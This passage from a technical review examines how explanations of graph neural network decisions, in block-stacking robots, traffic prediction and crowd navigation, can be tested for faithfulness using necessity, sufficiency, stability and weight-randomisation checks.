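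The masks may not fully support this sentence. The rule for stacking doesn't require relations between nodes. A network could give each block a raw score that rises with the block's own height and falls if the block is already in a goal. The softmax would then compare these scores and pick the highest free block, without any use of messages along the edges. A display of the three most important edges would still show three edges. To rule this out, an engineer could cut all the edges and check whether the arm still picks the same block.

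The feature mask is also ambiguous, because each feature has a single entry that applies to every node. "Height was the most important feature" could therefore refer to the height of the chosen block, the other blocks or the goals.

Lin and colleagues used the explanations to find out why some policies did badly. They first compared two policies over 100 decisions in a task with five blocks. The policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) performed relatively poorly, and its most important feature was almost always height. The policy trained on demonstrations performed nearly optimally and relied on both height and whether a goal was unfilled. The difference makes sense because a policy that ignores which goals are full has no direct way to determine where the next block should go.

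They then compared four kinds of GNN, which differ in how they combine messages, on a harder task with three stacks of three blocks. "Attention" uses learned weights, "Sage" takes an average, "GCN" uses fixed edge weights, and "Gated" uses a recurrent unit, whose learned gates control how much of a node's old vector to keep.

| Network | Top features after 5 demonstrations | Top features after 15,000 | Success on three stacks |
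|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Height, unfilled | Height, unfilled | 1.0 |
| Sage | Height, unfilled | Height, unfilled | 0.994 |
| GCN | Height only | Height, unfilled | 0.881 |
| Gated | y-coordinate, height | y-coordinate, height | 0.6 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gated network overfits. A rule based on y and height may be good enough for a single stack, but it fails when several stacks have different y-coordinates. Including several stacks in the demonstrations might fix this. More demonstrations of the same kind would probably not help, since the gated network's top features were the same after 15,000 demonstrations as after 5.

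The link between features and success is weaker than it looks in the table. The success rates come from networks trained on 20 demonstrations, while the explanations come from other networks trained on 5 or 15,000. For GCN, the feature "unfilled" appears only with the larger set, so the GCN that scored 0.881 may not have relied on it. The comparison also covers only four networks, and when Lin and colleagues interpreted the features of the one that failed, they already knew it had failed.

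The paper reports no test of whether the explanations are faithful. One easy test would have been to mark an empty goal as full and check whether the attention network changes its choice more often than the gated one. Detection errors on the real arm gave some accidental evidence that the attention policy uses the "unfilled" feature, because the arm used attention policies and chose wrong goals when full ones registered as empty. These errors do not support the sentences about relationships between nodes.

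### The traffic study

*Towards explainable motion prediction using heterogeneous graph representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2023) uses attention, GNNExplainer and changes to the scene to explain a single network, XHGP. From two seconds of past movement, XHGP predicts where one vehicle will drive in the next six seconds, giving ten possible paths with probabilities. It is meant to help a self-driving car anticipate other vehicles, so the explanations concern a prediction, not the car's own decision.

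XHGP's graph has nodes for vehicles, pedestrians and 20-metre pieces of lane. Edges connect consecutive or neighbouring pieces of lane to each other, vehicles to nearby lanes, and vehicles to other vehicles and pedestrians within 20 metres. One kind of attention weights the neighbours within each type of edge, and another weights the edge types. The data came from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore.

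The attention analysis combines both kinds of weight into one score per edge. For vehicle i and neighbour j, with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ, the published formula for the raw score is aᵀLeakyReLU([Wzᵢ ‖ Wzⱼ]). This is the sum of a term that depends only on zᵢ and a term that depends only on zⱼ. Within one layer and one type of edge, it therefore ranks any neighbours that vehicles share in the same order for each vehicle, a limitation that Brody and colleagues proved for GAT. The network also computes these weights once per scene, before it generates the ten paths, so they can't explain why one predicted path turns right and another goes straight.

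GNNExplainer can show which entities matter for each path a network predicts. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues fitted its masks to keep a chosen path close to the original prediction, which avoids rewarding a mask for increasing the network's confidence. At a T-junction, the most important edge for the right turn came from pedestrians crossing the road. For the less probable path straight on, surrounding cars became more important and the pedestrians on the pavement less so.

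Across the validation scenes, lanes scored as the most influential nodes. For the most probable path, the most influential edges connected the vehicle to pedestrians and other vehicles. Some parked cars and people on the pavement also scored highly, although they took no part in the manoeuvre. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggest that the network uses them to locate the edge of the road, because its lane nodes describe only centrelines. If so, the explanation is faithful even though it looks wrong, and hiding these entities to "correct" the scores would remove a real part of the calculation.

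In a busy city-centre scene, attention and GNNExplainer highlighted similar edges, but GNNExplainer responded more to everything connected to the vehicle. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues compared the methods numerically, counting an edge as important if its score was at least 0.8.

| Measure | GNNExplainer | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the graph left out of the explanation | 0.81 | 0.64 |
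| Share of predictions that changed without the important part | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Share of predictions that changed with only the important part | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The paper describes the two methods' results as similar, but similar totals don't show that the methods picked the same edges, and it reports no edge-by-edge comparison. Attention seems slightly better in the middle row, but it removed 36% of the graph, compared with 19% for GNNExplainer. The bottom row, where the paper defines lower values as better, is the most troubling because the parts that each method marked as important almost never reproduced the original path on their own. Either the explanations omitted much of what the network needed, or cutting so much of the graph disrupted the network regardless of which edges remained. Results for random edges would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper gives none.

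The reported values also need some caution, because they are exactly the same in the published paper and the 2022 preprint by Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, even though the two versions define equal paths differently. The published paper counts two paths as equal if they lie within two metres of each other, while the preprint required them to be identical, which is much stricter for continuous paths.

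The scene edits gave more direct evidence. In one scene, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues rerouted a bicycle across the vehicle's path and removed the car in front. Seven of the ten predicted paths then slowed sharply, and three turned right. When they placed a stationary car ahead in another scene, most paths turned right, the most probable one continued straight at a much lower speed, and one improbable path left the road. These cases show that a single road user can change the prediction. Removing one piece of lane changed almost nothing, but removing several made the network predict a different route. Leave-one-out would therefore score each piece near zero, even though together the pieces have a large effect on the prediction.

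They also removed lanes or road users at random across the dataset, to imitate a detector that misses some of them. The error below is the average distance in metres between the true path and the best of five predictions.

| Share still detected | Error with lanes missing | Error with road users missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| 0% | 2.72 | 1.38 |

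Removing 5% of the lanes reduced accuracy almost as much as removing all other road users. This agrees with the finding that lane nodes were the most influential, but fits less well with the pictures, where thick lines to pedestrians and cars seem to explain where the vehicle will go. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the pictures show single predictions and deliberately leave out the lanes, while the table gives average accuracy over many scenes, in most of which nobody was in the way. XHGP also uses lanes twice, once in the graph and again when it generates paths along them, so removing a lane removes a possible prediction as well as information. An accurate caption for the pictures would state that they rank road users against each other, and that the road itself had more influence than any of them.

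*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) also supports the view that neighbours often matter little in traffic prediction. It applied a variant of Shapley values to leading predictors and found that, on standard benchmarks, the networks used only the past path of the person or vehicle being predicted. In a task with richer social interaction, they did use the neighbours to some extent. According to Jost and colleagues, the study also inserted random dummy road users, which scored almost the same as the real neighbours. An engineer could run this check on any ranking, because the real pedestrians' scores mean little if an invented one scores as high.

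Jost and colleagues studied newer predictors and found that neighbours influence predictions, but inconsistently. For a network called QEANet, tested on nuScenes, the error of the best of ten predictions was 1.05 m with all neighbours and 1.12 m with none. It fell to 0.96 m with only the neighbours whose Shapley values showed that they improved accuracy, so many neighbours made the prediction worse. Part of the drop to 0.96 m results from the test's design, because Jost and colleagues used the true path both to select the helpful neighbours and to measure the error. Neighbours mattered more in a dataset from the company Waymo, where removing them all raised the error of a network called MTR from 0.70 to 0.89.

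These Shapley values divide the prediction's accuracy among the entities, not the predicted path itself. A cyclist who shifts the predicted path three metres in the wrong direction is scored as reducing accuracy, even though few entities influenced the output more. Ranking entities by these scores would therefore poorly explain why the network predicted a turn.

Jost and colleagues also trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random seeds. Within one trained network, the same neighbours usually helped or hurt from run to run, but agreement across the five networks about which neighbours helped was close to chance. A ranking that is faithful to one network could therefore be false for another with the same design, training data and nearly the same accuracy, so explanations may not hold after a robot's policy is retrained.

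## Testing a ranking for necessity and sufficiency

An engineer can test a ranking by removing entities from the graph and rerunning the network that made the decision. If the robot stopped because of the top-ranked entities, it should drive on when they are removed and still stop when only they remain. Researchers rely heavily on these tests because neither requires a known correct ranking. But the result depends on how the engineer measures the change in the network's output. In the stop-or-go example, a common measure ranks pedestrian A first, although A's presence made the robot less likely to stop.

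### The procedure

The engineer first decides which output to test and how many entities, k, the explanation may name. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on the full graph G and record the decision and its probability, p(G).
2. Remove the set S of the k top-ranked entities and run the network on the rest, which gives p(G∖S).
3. Keep only S and the robot's own node, and run the network again, which gives p(S).
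4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random sets of k entities from the same scene.

Here p is always the probability of the original decision. If the robot stopped, all three values are probabilities of stopping, even if the network now gives driving on a higher probability.

In a crowd network that evaluates candidate actions, the engineer also has to remove the person from the immediate reward calculation. Otherwise, if the reward penalizes near-collisions, the robot may keep avoiding someone who is no longer in the network's graph.

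The random sets show how much of the effect would occur whichever entities were removed. In the stop-or-go example, B is the only one of the three entities whose removal changes the decision, so removing one at random changes it one time in three. If removing an explainer's top entity changed the decision in only 33% of such scenes, the explainer would be no better than guessing.

All sets in a comparison should also be the same size. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that an explanation consisting of the whole graph gets the best possible scores. For example, a list of all three stop-or-go entities passes both tests, because keeping them all gives the original scene and removing them all leaves an empty graph, which scores −0.3. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for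 Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) therefore compares explainers at matched sparsity, so each leaves out the same share of the graph. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), however, could match sizes only roughly, because two of the explainers it tested don't rank the edges.

Explainers that produce masks need a cut-off as well. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tests masks both as they are and after converting them to yes-or-no values at a threshold of 0.5. With such a threshold, lowering every pedestrian's mask value from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the explanation from the whole crowd to nobody.

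### The formulas

Necessity is the fall in the probability of the original decision when the top-ranked entities are gone, averaged over scenes. Most papers call it Fidelity+:

Fid+ = average of [p(G) − p(G∖S)]

Higher values are better. Sufficiency uses the fall that remains when only those entities are present, usually called Fidelity−:

Fid− = average of [p(G) − p(S)]

Lower values are better, so "sufficiency gap" is a clearer name. Zheng and colleagues also list the difference between the two:

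FidΔ = Fid+ − Fid−

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives another combination, the characterisation score. It is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, so one poor result pulls the whole score down:

Charact = 2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) / [Fid+ + (1 − Fid−)]

According to Zheng and colleagues, the benchmark GraphXAI uses the KL divergence instead, the same measure of distance between sets of shares that the gaze study used. A usual way to keep the result between 0 and 1 is

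Unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(P(G) ‖ P(S)))

where P(G) and P(S) are the network's probabilities for all its outputs on the full graph and on the kept entities. Zero means that the two sets of probabilities are identical.

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also defines an accuracy version of Fid+ and Fid−, which counts how often the prediction matches the label y before and after the change. If y is the correct answer, this version is unsuitable for explaining errors. Suppose a robot wrongly stops for a reflection, and an explainer correctly names the reflection. Removing it makes the robot correctly drive on. The number of correct predictions rises from 0 to 1, so Fid+ is 0 − 1 = −1, the worst possible score, even though the explanation is faithful. The label y should instead be the robot's original decision.

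Researchers also use the names inconsistently. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* uses "fidelity" for the fall after removal, while *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses it for the match between predictions on the explanation and on the full graph. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, uses the term "comprehensiveness" instead of "necessity". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) nearly swaps the usual meanings of Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. It computes Fidelity+ by adding the top-ranked features back to an emptied graph, and Fidelity− by removing those features.

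Papers also differ on whether a higher score is better. *GInX-Eval* (2023) averages the absolute change when only the explanation remains, then subtracts the result from 1 so that higher is better. A score of 0.9 for the kept entities could therefore be very good or very bad, depending on the paper.

### A measure that picks the wrong pedestrian

In the stop-or-go example, the original probability of stopping is 0.565. The table shows tests of A and B as one-entity explanations. Each test deletes entities and measures the absolute change in this probability, calculated from rounded values.

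| Entity | p(stop) without it | p(stop) with it alone | Unsigned necessity | Unsigned sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 0.721 | 0.450 | 0.156 | 0.115 |
| Pedestrian B | 0.412 | 0.846 | 0.153 | 0.281 |

A has the higher necessity and the smaller gap, so it wins both tests. With these unsigned values, A also wins on the characterisation score, by 0.27 to 0.25, and on KL-based unfaithfulness, where A gets 0.026 and B gets 0.200. All four measures agree because none of them records the direction of the change, so their agreement is not strong evidence for A.

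If we keep the signs, A's necessity is −0.156, because the robot is more likely to stop without A. B's necessity is 0.153. The sufficiency gap is 0.115 for A and −0.281 for B, so B now scores better on both tests. FidΔ is −0.271 for A and 0.434 for B.

The robot's decisions give the clearest result. It still stops without A and drives on with A alone, so A is neither necessary nor sufficient for the decision to stop. B is both, because the robot drives on without B and stops with B alone.

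An engineer should therefore keep the sign and test the decision that the explanation mentions. For "the robot stopped because of B", the test has to check whether the robot still stops, and for "the robot slowed down because of B", it has to check the speed. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* describes measures that do this across a dataset. The probability of necessity is the percentage of graphs in which removing the explanation changes the prediction, and the probability of sufficiency is the percentage in which the explanation alone reproduces it.

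Counting how many decisions change misses score changes too small to alter a decision. If the stop score is 8, removing a pedestrian who contributed 5 leaves the decision unchanged, and so does removing one who contributed nothing. Signed changes in the score can distinguish the two. But averaging signed changes can mislead, because a rise of 0.3 in one scene cancels a fall of 0.3 in another. It makes sense to report both the share of changed decisions and the spread of the signed changes.

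Unsigned measures are useful for testing whether certain entities account for how confident the network was. B fails that test because the network is much more confident with B alone. But people who ask why a robot stopped rarely want to know why its probability of stopping was 0.565.

### The out-of-distribution objection

If removing entities changes the decision, those entities may have mattered, or the network may have received a graph unlike any in its training data, in which case its output may mean little. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with MUTAG, a dataset of molecules in which a group of atoms with only two edges largely determines the correct label. The molecules in the dataset are much larger, so testing sufficiency on that group alone means giving the network something it never had to classify in training.

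The effect can bias the result in either direction. If a policy outputs "stop" for most unfamiliar graphs, then in a scene where the robot stopped, almost any entity seems sufficient and almost none seems necessary. If the policy instead outputs "drive on" for unfamiliar graphs, almost every large removal seems to eliminate the reason for stopping.

In crowds, necessity tests with a small k should be more trustworthy than sufficiency tests because they keep the scene closer to the training data. For example, if a crowd policy trained with 5 to 20 people, removing one person from a group of 20 leaves 19, which is still within the training range, while keeping only one person falls outside it.

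Comparing against random sets of equal size partly controls for the graph's unfamiliarity, because removing a random set also produces an unfamiliar graph. But the top-ranked entities are often the ones closest to the robot. Removing the three nearest people leaves an empty ring around the robot, which removing three random people usually doesn't.

The problem occurs in practice. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues found in *F-Fidelity* (2024) that plain fidelity sometimes gave random explainers better scores than explainers whose output matched the known correct answer. Researchers have since proposed several fixes.

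### Removing only part of the explanation

Robust fidelity, from the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, removes fewer edges. For necessity, the software removes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁. For sufficiency, it keeps the whole explanation and each edge outside it with probability α₂. It repeats this many times and averages the changes in predicted probability. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the plain measures. Setting α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 leaves every graph intact, which avoids unfamiliar inputs but always gives a score of zero. Zheng and colleagues used α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, with 50 samples.

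They tested the measures on four datasets in which a known pattern determines the label. They damaged the correct explanation by removing some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones, in varying proportions, then checked whether the measures ranked the damaged explanations correctly. Necessity should fall as the damage grows, so the ideal rank correlation between the two is −1. The table shows four of the eight combinations of network and dataset. GIN is a type of GNN that sums its messages.

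| Network and dataset | Plain necessity | Robust necessity |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Robust necessity reached −0.99 or −1 in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, it ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order, as plain necessity did. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this task. It is also possible that this network didn't rely on the planted grid. An explanation that named the grid would then be unfaithful, and its low score may have been correct.

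Robust fidelity assumes that the network still gives reasonable outputs when about a tenth of the edges are missing. It also adds little for the short explanations that robots usually give. If the explanation has a single edge, the software removes it in 10% of samples and changes nothing in the rest. The expected score is exactly 0.1 times the plain score, so the ranking of single pedestrians stays the same. With three edges, the software removes none of them in 73% of samples and all three in only 0.1%.

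### Fine-tuning a copy of the network

Another option is to train a new network on graphs with entities deleted, so that such graphs are no longer unfamiliar to it. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), an earlier method from computer vision, deletes whatever an explainer marks from the training images and trains a new network on the result. This can leak information, because the pattern of deletions may reveal the answer. Suppose an explainer always marks the person directly ahead for deletion when the robot should stop. The new network could learn that a gap directly ahead means "stop", and its good performance would make the deleted person seem unimportant.

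F-Fidelity avoids this by deleting parts of the input at random. The software copies the network and continues training the copy on inputs that lack up to a share β of their elements. The test then uses the copy, and never removes more than that share. For an explanation with s out of N elements, the removal rate is

α⁺ = min(α, βN/s)

where α is the rate that the engineer originally chose. One copy serves for every explainer, whereas ROAR needs a new network for each.

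Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding known amounts of noise to explanations of image classifiers, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. The ideal rank correlation for necessity is again −1. For one set of explanations on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the correlation was 0.81 for plain fidelity, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. The first three measures therefore tended to rank noisier explanations higher. On two text datasets, plain fidelity worked about as well as F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues recommend first checking how robust a network is to random masking, and using the simpler measure if it is robust enough. Their main experiments covered images, time series and text, but not graphs.

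F-Fidelity may also help choose k. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the necessity score rises as the explanation grows, until the explanation includes every element of the most influential group, and falls once the explanation is large enough. The proof assumes that the explainer already ranks the elements correctly, that all elements within a group matter equally, and that the copy handles missing elements perfectly.

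A bigger assumption for robots is that the copy can stand in for the deployed policy. Fine-tuning trains the copy to produce the original answer from an incomplete input. If people in the training scenes often walk in pairs, the copy may learn to stop for a lone pedestrian because a second one has probably been removed. The deployed policy might drive on in the same scene. The copy therefore estimates the original answer for the full scene, while the engineer wants to know what the deployed policy would do without the removed pedestrian.

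*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* moves further from the deployed network by proposing to train new networks with the explanations as guidance and measure how well those networks generalise. The paper argues that high fidelity doesn't guarantee that an explanation reflects the process that generated the data. This is a reasonable test of whether an explainer has found the real cause of a chemical property. But when a robot stops, we want to explain the network's decision, so a faithful explanation should include any spurious pattern the network relied on.

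### Replacing messages with noise

*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method of removal causes part of the problem. Masks multiply messages by numbers below 1, which shrinks the messages as well as making them less informative. The next layer receives smaller inputs than it did in training, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. A change in the output might therefore come from the smaller messages rather than the missing information.

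Their alternative replaces a message m with a random vector ε of the same length:

m̃ = √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

At ρ = 1 the message is intact, and at ρ = 0 it is pure noise. Because ε points in a random direction, the average squared length of m̃ equals that of m for every ρ.

Luo and colleagues compared noise with masking on two chemistry tasks, using the known correct explanations. Noise disturbed the network less than masking did, reducing the shift in its internal representation by 70.9% on average and the loss in the original prediction by 78.8%. But a useful test also has to separate good explanations from bad ones, and their results for random explanations are less encouraging on that point.

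| Task and method | Prediction loss, correct explanation | Prediction loss, random explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rings, masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Counting rings, noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Largest ring, masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Largest ring, noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

On the second task, masking favoured the correct explanation over a random one by 0.12, while noise didn't distinguish between them. The spreads are large compared with these differences, so this is only a warning sign. Luo and colleagues designed noise corruption for their explainer, also called NICE, not as a measure of fidelity.

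Using it to test a robot would assume that a random message of normal length is closer to what the network saw in training than a missing one. It also wouldn't show what the robot would do if an entity were absent. In the stop-or-go example, each message is a single number, so B's message of 2.0 can only be replaced by 2.0 or −2.0. Half the samples leave B unchanged, and the other half make B an equally strong reason to drive on. Real messages have many dimensions, so exact reversals are unlikely, but noise still doesn't represent an absent pedestrian. One of *BAGEL*'s measures has the same problem, because it keeps the explanation and adds noise to the rest of the input.

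### Two meanings of removal

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, compare deleting an edge (structural deletion) with zeroing its message (message suppression). They prove that the two always give the same output if, in every layer, adding a zero message leaves the combined message unchanged and the weights on the remaining messages don't depend on which edges exist. Attention doesn't meet the condition on weights.

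The choice between deletion and zeroing arises both when an explainer builds a ranking and when an engineer tests it. Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to build one ranking for deletion and another for zeroing. They then removed the top 10% to 50% of the edges in each ranking, by deletion and by zeroing, and measured the fall in the network's output. On nine GIN networks, which meet both conditions, the two tests agreed to within 0.00001. That left 11 combinations of dataset and network suitable for comparison, three of them with GATv2 attention. In 10 of the 11, how the rankings compared depended on the type of removal used in the test. In nine, each ranking did better than the other when the test used the type of removal it was built for.

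An evaluator can therefore unintentionally favour an explainer. The stop-or-go example shows the same dependence. With zeroing, unsigned necessity is 0.015 for A and 0.149 for B, and the unsigned sufficiency gap is 0.124 for A and 0.010 for B. B does better on both tests, so the earlier reversal depended on both deletion and the use of unsigned measures.

The evidence is narrower for other explainers and networks. With GNNExplainer, each ranking did best on its matching test in only four of the 11 combinations, and repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly related rankings. All the datasets were for classifying whole graphs, and the three attention networks all classified molecules. Di Mauro and colleagues found that some results changed when they measured probabilities instead of raw scores, or treated the two directions of an edge as one unit. They recommend that researchers report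 these choices.

Di Mauro and colleagues make the question precise but don't solve the out-of-distribution problem. They acknowledge that deletion can create implausible graphs and that suppression can create internal states that never occurred in training. Deletion fits the claim that a robot stopped because of a pedestrian, so an engineer has good reason to accept its risks and check how unusual the scene is without the deleted entities.

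### Redundant entities

Even with a familiar scene and the right kind of removal, removing entities one at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out scores. It gives a necessity of zero to each of two pedestrians who would stop the robot alone, and full credit to each of two who block the corridor only together. The engineer can distinguish these cases by comparing the results of the necessity and sufficiency tests.

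| Scene | A removed | Only A kept | A and B removed | Only A and B kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either pedestrian is enough | Stops | Stops | Drives on | Stops |
| Both pedestrians are needed | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |

An entity that is sufficient but not necessary has a substitute somewhere in the scene, while one that is necessary but not sufficient works only in combination with another entity. Measures that combine necessity and sufficiency into one score hide this difference. In the first row, A is fully sufficient (its sufficiency gap is 0), but its necessity is 0, so its characterisation score is 0, the same as that of a cart that had no effect.

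Robust fidelity also handles redundancy badly. With α₁ = 0.1, it removes both pedestrians in only 1% of samples. If the probability of stopping falls from 1 to 0 only when both are gone, the pair gets a score of 0.01.

The solution is to remove groups of entities, but the number of groups grows quickly. Ten entities form 45 pairs and 120 triples, while 20 form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. For a crowd network with ten entities and 80 candidate actions, testing only the pairs takes 45 × 80 = 3,600 forward passes per decision.

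A faster search removes entities in ranked order until the decision changes, then returns them one at a time. If returning an entity restores the original decision, the software removes it again. Suppose a robot stops for a scene whose entities are ranked cart, pedestrian A, pedestrian B. It drives on only after all three are removed. Returning the cart makes no difference, so it stays in the graph. Returning either pedestrian makes the robot stop again, so the search ends with the two pedestrians as the group responsible. The search takes at most about 2n runs for n entities. It finds only one group, though, and a different order might lead to another.

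Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, form the groups before testing anything. Their example is a nitro group in a molecule, whose edges contribute more together than the sum of their separate effects. The method, SeeExplainer, starts with the nodes that have the most links and assigns the other nodes to them by following edges outwards. It splits a cluster further if the two halves have a higher combined ratio of edges to nodes than the whole. It then removes each cluster as a unit:

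I(cluster) = φ(G) − φ(G∖cluster)

where φ is the network's raw score for the true label. A cluster joins the explanation if its effect exceeds the average effect of removing one edge. Chen and colleagues give the cost as O((m + n) log n) for n nodes and m edges, far below the cost of trying every set. Computing that average still requires running the network once per edge.

SeeExplainer handles entities that work together, but it finds redundant ones only if they fall into the same cluster. Its clusters depend on the pattern of links, which is uninformative in many robot graphs. If every person is linked only to the robot, or everybody is linked to everybody, the number of links can't show which two pedestrians belong together. For a robot, testing all pairs among the five nearest people seems more promising. This takes ten removals, and an engineer can justify the choice of people by geometry.

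### Removing a pedestrian from a simulation

All the tests so far edit the graph at one moment and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. In a simulator, an engineer can go back a few seconds, remove the pedestrian from the corridor and run the scene again. The other people then adjust their paths, the robot's sensors detect anyone the pedestrian was hiding, and a policy with memory builds that memory without the pedestrian. The simulator produces the new graphs, so a policy trained in the same simulator is less likely to receive an input it can't handle.

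The result depends on when the engineer removes the pedestrian. If the pedestrian disappears one step before the stop, the policy's memory still contains them. If they are missing from the start of the episode, the robot may take another route and never reach the corridor. The engineer should also run the original scene several times. If simulated people move partly at random and the robot stops in only 60% of the unedited runs, one run without a stop is not enough to conclude that removing the pedestrian made the difference.

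Deleting an entity's node from the graph tests whether the network used it, while removing the entity from the simulation and re-running the scene tests the broader question of whether it led to the event. Suppose that pedestrian A is walking slowly in front of B, and the robot stops because B is in the way. Without A, B walks faster and clears the corridor before the robot arrives, so the robot doesn't stop. A was therefore a cause of the stop, even if A's node had no effect on the network's output. In that case, it would be false to say that the network relied on A. The engineer needs both tests to separate the two claims.

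Simulated removal also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because a robot with two people in its way still stops when one of them is removed. The result depends on the simulator's accuracy as well. Simulated pedestrians follow a programmed model of walking, and simulated sensors may not reproduce faults such as detecting a reflection as a cart. If such a fault caused a real robot to stop, the simulated robot may drive through the reconstructed scene without stopping, so the engineer can't test the decision to stop.

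## Testing a ranking for stability and against known answers

An engineer can also test the explainer itself by running it again, replacing the network's weights with random ones, comparing it with other explainers, or applying it to a network trained on a task whose rule is known. These checks can expose a bad ranking, but a ranking can pass any of them without being faithful.

### Running the explainer again

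GNNExplainer starts its search from random numbers, so two runs on the same decision can return different edges. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) measured the differences over five runs on Tree-Grid, a synthetic dataset with planted grids. The average distance between the top six edges from different runs was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer, which trains one small network to produce masks for every graph. If this distance counts each edge that appears in only one of two lists, about two of GNNExplainer's six edges changed from run to run. Adding a training term that aligns internal vectors lowered the distances to 2.13 for GNNExplainer and 0.13 for PGExplainer.

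If five runs of the explainer on the same stop rank pedestrian A first three times and the cart first twice, the variation comes from the explainer, because the network made the same calculation each time. A log that reports only the first run is therefore unreliable. Variation can also show the engineer that two entities can replace each other. If either of two pedestrians alone would make the robot stop, one run may keep the first pedestrian and the next run the second, and each result is a sufficient explanation.

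Getting the same ranking on every run is only weak evidence that the ranking is faithful. Attention weights, saliency and integrated gradients involve no random numbers, so they always return the same ranking for the same network and scene. In the stop-or-go example, sorting by attention wrongly puts pedestrian A first on every run.

A stricter check moves the entities slightly, for a robot by about the detector's usual error, perhaps a few centimetres. *BAGEL* treats an explanation as more stable the less it changes when the input changes. But a faithful ranking sometimes has to change. In the stop-or-go example, if pedestrian A's unnormalised attention is 18, the final score is 0.009 and the robot stops, mainly because of B. If a small movement raises that attention to 20, the score is −0.008 and the robot drives on. Deleting A would now raise the score by 0.96, far more than deleting the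 cart would, so A is the main reason for driving on. An explainer that still named B would be stable but wrong. A changed ranking should therefore count as a fault only if the decision stays the same and the network's score barely moves. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) measures stability and faithfulness separately for nine explanation methods.

### Retraining with a new seed

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, studied how GNNExplainer's results change when the network changes. They trained GCN, GAT and GIN networks with one to four layers to distinguish two kinds of 300-node random graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs place links at random. Barabási–Albert graphs grow by adding nodes that tend to link to well-connected ones, which produces a few hubs. Each node had four features, which were its degree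 (number of links), its neighbours' average degree, its clustering coefficient (how often its neighbours are linked to each other) and its core number. The core number is the largest k for which the node belongs to a part of the graph where every node has at least k links to other nodes in that part.

Every neural network classified the graphs with 100% accuracy. GNNExplainer gave each feature an importance between 0 and 1, which changed with the type of neural network and the number of layers. It also changed when Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov set the length of the node vectors to 16 or used a new random seed. Only the low importance of clustering was consistent. The second task used four real networks, including US airports and the Internet, each with 300 rewired copies in three classes of 100. Accuracy was again 100%, and the importances varied even more.

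Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov give two possible causes for the effect of the seed. The retrained network may have learned to rely on different features, or GNNExplainer may have found a different mask. Only the second is a fault in the explainer. To tell them apart, an engineer can rerun the explainer with several seeds on one frozen network, then retrain the network and compare the results. The first cause is plausible, since Jost and colleagues found that retrained traffic predictors differed in which neighbours helped.

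The study also criticises GNNExplainer for rarely ranking degree first, although degree distribution is the main theoretical difference between the two kinds of graph. This is less worrying than the seed results, because a network could classify the graphs largely by core number, and an explanation that ranked core number first would then be faithful. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph arrives with three links, almost every node has a core number of 3. An Erdős–Rényi graph with as many links has some nodes with only one or two, whose core numbers must be lower. The seed results, however, concern features averaged over whole graphs and don't show how often a different seed would change which pedestrian GNNExplainer ranks first.

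### Randomising the network's weights

A display that always highlights the nearest pedestrian is stable because its output doesn't depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check that detects such methods. The engineer replaces the trained weights with random ones and runs the explainer again on the same input. If the ranking stays the same, it cannot reflect what the network learned.

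Adebayo and colleagues use the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ as an example. Its gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights has to change a gradient explanation. For a deep network, they randomise all the weights at once, randomise the layers cumulatively, or randomise only a single layer.

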